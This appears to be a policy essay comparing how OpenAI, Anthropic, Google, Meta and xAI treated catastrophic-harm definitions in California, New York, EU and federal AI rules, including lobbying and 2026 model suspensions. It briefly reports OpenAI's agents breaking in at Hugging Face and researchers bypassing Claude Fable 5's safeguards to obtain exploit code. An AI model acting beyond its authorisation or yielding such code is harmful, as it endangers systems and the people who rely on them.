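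Anthropic engaged with the bill's text most closely. In July 2024 it offered support if legislators dropped a proposed new agency and stopped the state from suing before any harm had occurred. A company would instead be liable after a catastrophe if its safety plan had been poor. Legislators adopted much of this, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* later called the bill imperfect but described the company as "positive about it overall".

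Anthropic left the bill's definition of harm largely alone and sought to change its enforcement, as a company that wants a public definition ought to do. Its changes also made the bill weaker, because they relied on liability, which comes too late to prevent a pandemic. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted government to be able to block a model before release. OpenAI had moved the other way, from asking for licences to proposing tests that could not stop a release.

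Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, since a small specialised model might do just as much harm.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

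The law attaches no probability to "foreseeable and material", and neither does Anthropic's later framework. Each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that includes its own capability thresholds. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its framework. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. A developer can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

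Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to testing with the federal government. That would have avoided duplicate work, but a company might have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary testing agreement it could leave. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased, and Meta called the law a positive step.

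OpenAI's conduct towards Encode, one of the bill's supporters, was worse than its letter. In August 2025, as part of its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its employee Nathan Calvin. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI said it was looking into Encode's links with Musk, whose side Encode had supported in court. OpenAI may have had a fair question about Encode's funding, but messages about a bill would do little to answer it.

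New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In that version, "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and might impose multimillion-dollar fines on smaller companies for technical mistakes. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who co-wrote it, replied that it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded, called the bill unworkable.

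Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording close to that of California's AI law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

The companies' opposition faded between 2024 and the end of 2025, although the harms in these laws are much the same as in SB 1047. The main difference is that SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have forbidden some releases, while the laws that passed mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. Most of the companies seem to have objected little to others defining a catastrophe, as long as the definition did not stop them from releasing anything.

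### The European code

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" so broadly that it includes negative effects on "society as a whole". The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, narrows this down. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also write down in advance how much of each risk they will accept and why, so they still set the thresholds first, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge them.

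Signing the code is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, though Google warned that the rules might slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said that other parts, particularly those on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

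Kaplan had a point about uncertainty, but a company that objected mainly to copyright or paperwork could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta still has to obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Asked for other ways to comply; welcomed it once signed | Welcomed the amended version | Signed |
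| **Anthropic** | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Criticised the first version; welcomed the amended one | Signed |
| **Google** | Opposed | Did not endorse | No clear public position | Signed, with reservations |
| **Meta** | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | Opposed through the AI Alliance | Refused |
| **xAI** | Musk in favour | Did not endorse | No clear public position | Signed the safety chapter only |

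### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these as malfunctions or other incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

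Suppose 10 million Europeans a month ask a chatbot about a symptom, and 1 in 100,000 of them soon dies of the illness causing it. That is 100 deaths a month. In some of these cases, the chatbot may have told a man with chest pains to rest, and he may have stayed home because of that advice or may have planned to stay home anyway. The word "indirectly" could cover all such cases or hardly any, so one developer might report dozens of deaths a month and another none, both in good faith.

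The definition is just as hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody died and no power station stopped, so the break-in is a serious incident only if it did "serious" harm to property or broke a law that protects fundamental rights. Data protection law probably qualifies, but then a single mishandled customer record might count as well.

The code of practice helps a little by setting deadlines for reporting events that the Act describes only loosely. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and ten for a death. In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but it applies to high-risk AI systems such as medical software, which come under a different part of the Act.

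Companies can reasonably ask for clarification here, and a developer could help by publishing a list of borderline cases and saying which it would report.

### One definition or fifty

OpenAI usually objects to state bills by arguing that AI companies need one national rule instead of fifty different ones. Under state definitions, the same disaster can count in one state but not in another. If a model acting on its own shut down the computers of a group of hospitals, seriously injuring 60 people and causing $700 million in damage, that would have been a critical harm under California's SB 1047, because the damage exceeds $500 million. It would also meet the definition in California's SB 53, because more than 50 people were injured. But it would have fallen short of both the injury and damage thresholds in the first version of New York's RAISE Act.

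Differing state laws are untidy but not very burdensome, because a developer can prepare for the strictest definition and satisfy the others at the same time. California requires a report within 15 days and New York requires one within 72 hours, so a company can send both within 72 hours. Fifty laws become a problem when they conflict, or when each requires its own audit of the same model. New York copied most of California's text, which suggests that states can reduce the differences themselves.

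To understand a company's position on preemption, it helps to know what the company wants in place of the state laws. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, with no federal safety standard to replace it, so supporting the moratorium meant opposing definitions in general. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, pressed the Senate to keep the moratorium. Amodei called it far too blunt in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That March, OpenAI had suggested giving companies relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which would also have left the country without a binding definition.

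The White House then tried to do some of this without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He kept campaigning on the issue and won his primary for the state Senate.

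Congress has since considered more defensible proposals, which would limit state AI laws in exchange for federal requirements on developers. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger version in September. According to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The bill would still override state laws. A company that objects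 only to the patchwork of state laws should find such a bargain attractive, even though the government could block its models.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies, their executives and their investors also spent heavily to influence which lawmakers would write the definitions. Most of their money for congressional races went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.

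Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025, according to the tracker Citation Needed. The network announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, though tallies based on election filings are lower.

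The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections and that Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The restriction may achieve less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a non-profit's other work can free up money for campaigns.

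Meta targeted state legislatures, putting $65 million into two super PACs of its own, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). A Meta executive cited a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", Quartz reported.

The most expensive fight was over Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the act.

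That spending is hard to explain only by a dislike of differing state laws. By June 2026 the RAISE Act largely matched California's law, and Bores was running for Congress, which could replace both with a national rule. Donors had little reason to keep him out if they only wanted a single definition, but a very good reason if they feared that definition would be strict.

Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI should not take all the blame for it. But he also co-signed November's call for society to set the limits on superintelligence. The two networks both support some guardrails and are not fully at odds even on preemption, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

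AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the election cycle. Most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The summer of 2026

While Congress debated definitions, the Trump administration chose to have officials judge models individually. An executive order of 2 June, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to create a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order said it did not authorise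 mandatory licensing. Trump had postponed an earlier version after technology executives reportedly objected, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the final text as narrower.

Ten days later the administration took a model off the market anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 10 June Amodei wrote that government should be able to block dangerous models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

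The department published no criteria, and its letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, says every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

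If Anthropic's account is right, the order applied a standard that no developer could meet, because every model's safeguards have some gap. A better standard would be based on how much a gap adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic complied with the order and trained a new filter. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

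Anthropic disputed the decision but repeated that government should have the power to block models, through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for ranking ways around a model's safeguards. The four criteria are how much ability the user gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. The scale is useful and is more than the government offered, but the first version gave no score at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should step in, which was the question the June order had raised.

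Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers before a general release. Quartz (2026) reports that access began with 20 partners and that Altman told staff the government was approving it "customer by customer". Nobody published the criteria for approval. OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest version of the model, had not reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote the company as saying that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

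OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after more federal testing. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, saying "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That may be legally accurate, but the Commerce Department had just shut down the newest models of OpenAI's main rival, so ignoring a request would have been risky. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, without listing them, and that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

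OpenAI asked for licences in 2023. A statutory licence has published conditions and a right of appeal, and OpenAI got neither in 2026, so it would be unfair to mock the company for disliking what it got.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the companies that attended a White House meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt.

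It is reasonable to keep some of the tests secret, since a published cyberattack benchmark could help attackers and lets developers train for the test. Those reasons don't justify hiding the meaning of "state-of-the-art" or how much danger the government will accept. Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. A few companies helped shape a limit that the people it protects currently can't read, even though those companies say the public should decide.

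### The companies by their record

Anthropic has the best record of the five on engaging with definitions. It was the only one to propose detailed changes to SB 1047 and then come to favor it, and the only one to endorse SB 53 before it became law. It also opposed the moratorium, even though a moratorium would have spared it some work. Its record on enforcement is weaker. In 2024 it helped remove the state's power to act before a catastrophe, and its leaked draft bill of October 2026 would have made it difficult to block a model, even though the company had called for a power to do so in June.

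OpenAI has the widest gap between what it has asked for and what it has accepted. It requested licences, opposed the first serious bill, sought a way around the second, and praised both state laws once doing so carried little risk. To its credit, it signed the whole European code, which is backed by a regulator.

Google tends to resist proposed rules and comply once they are settled, with little public comment in between. This is ordinary corporate behaviour, and Google has made fewer grand statements about democratic control to live up to. Meta has resisted most consistently, though it welcomed SB 53, which shows that it can accept a disclosure law.

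xAI is the hardest to place. Musk supported the strictest of the American bills when most of the industry opposed it, and his company signed the European chapter on safety, but it has also gone to court against Colorado's law. Those positions fit together if Musk wants rules on catastrophes and very few on anything else. He has not shown the same interest in working on the details.

The Senate bill will be a harder test than SB 53 because it may include a power to block models. According to Stan, the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. Each company will presumably send its comments to the negotiators in private. Any company could instead publish a copy of the bill marked up with its preferred threshold, which would let voters see whether it was trying to sharpen or weaken the definition.
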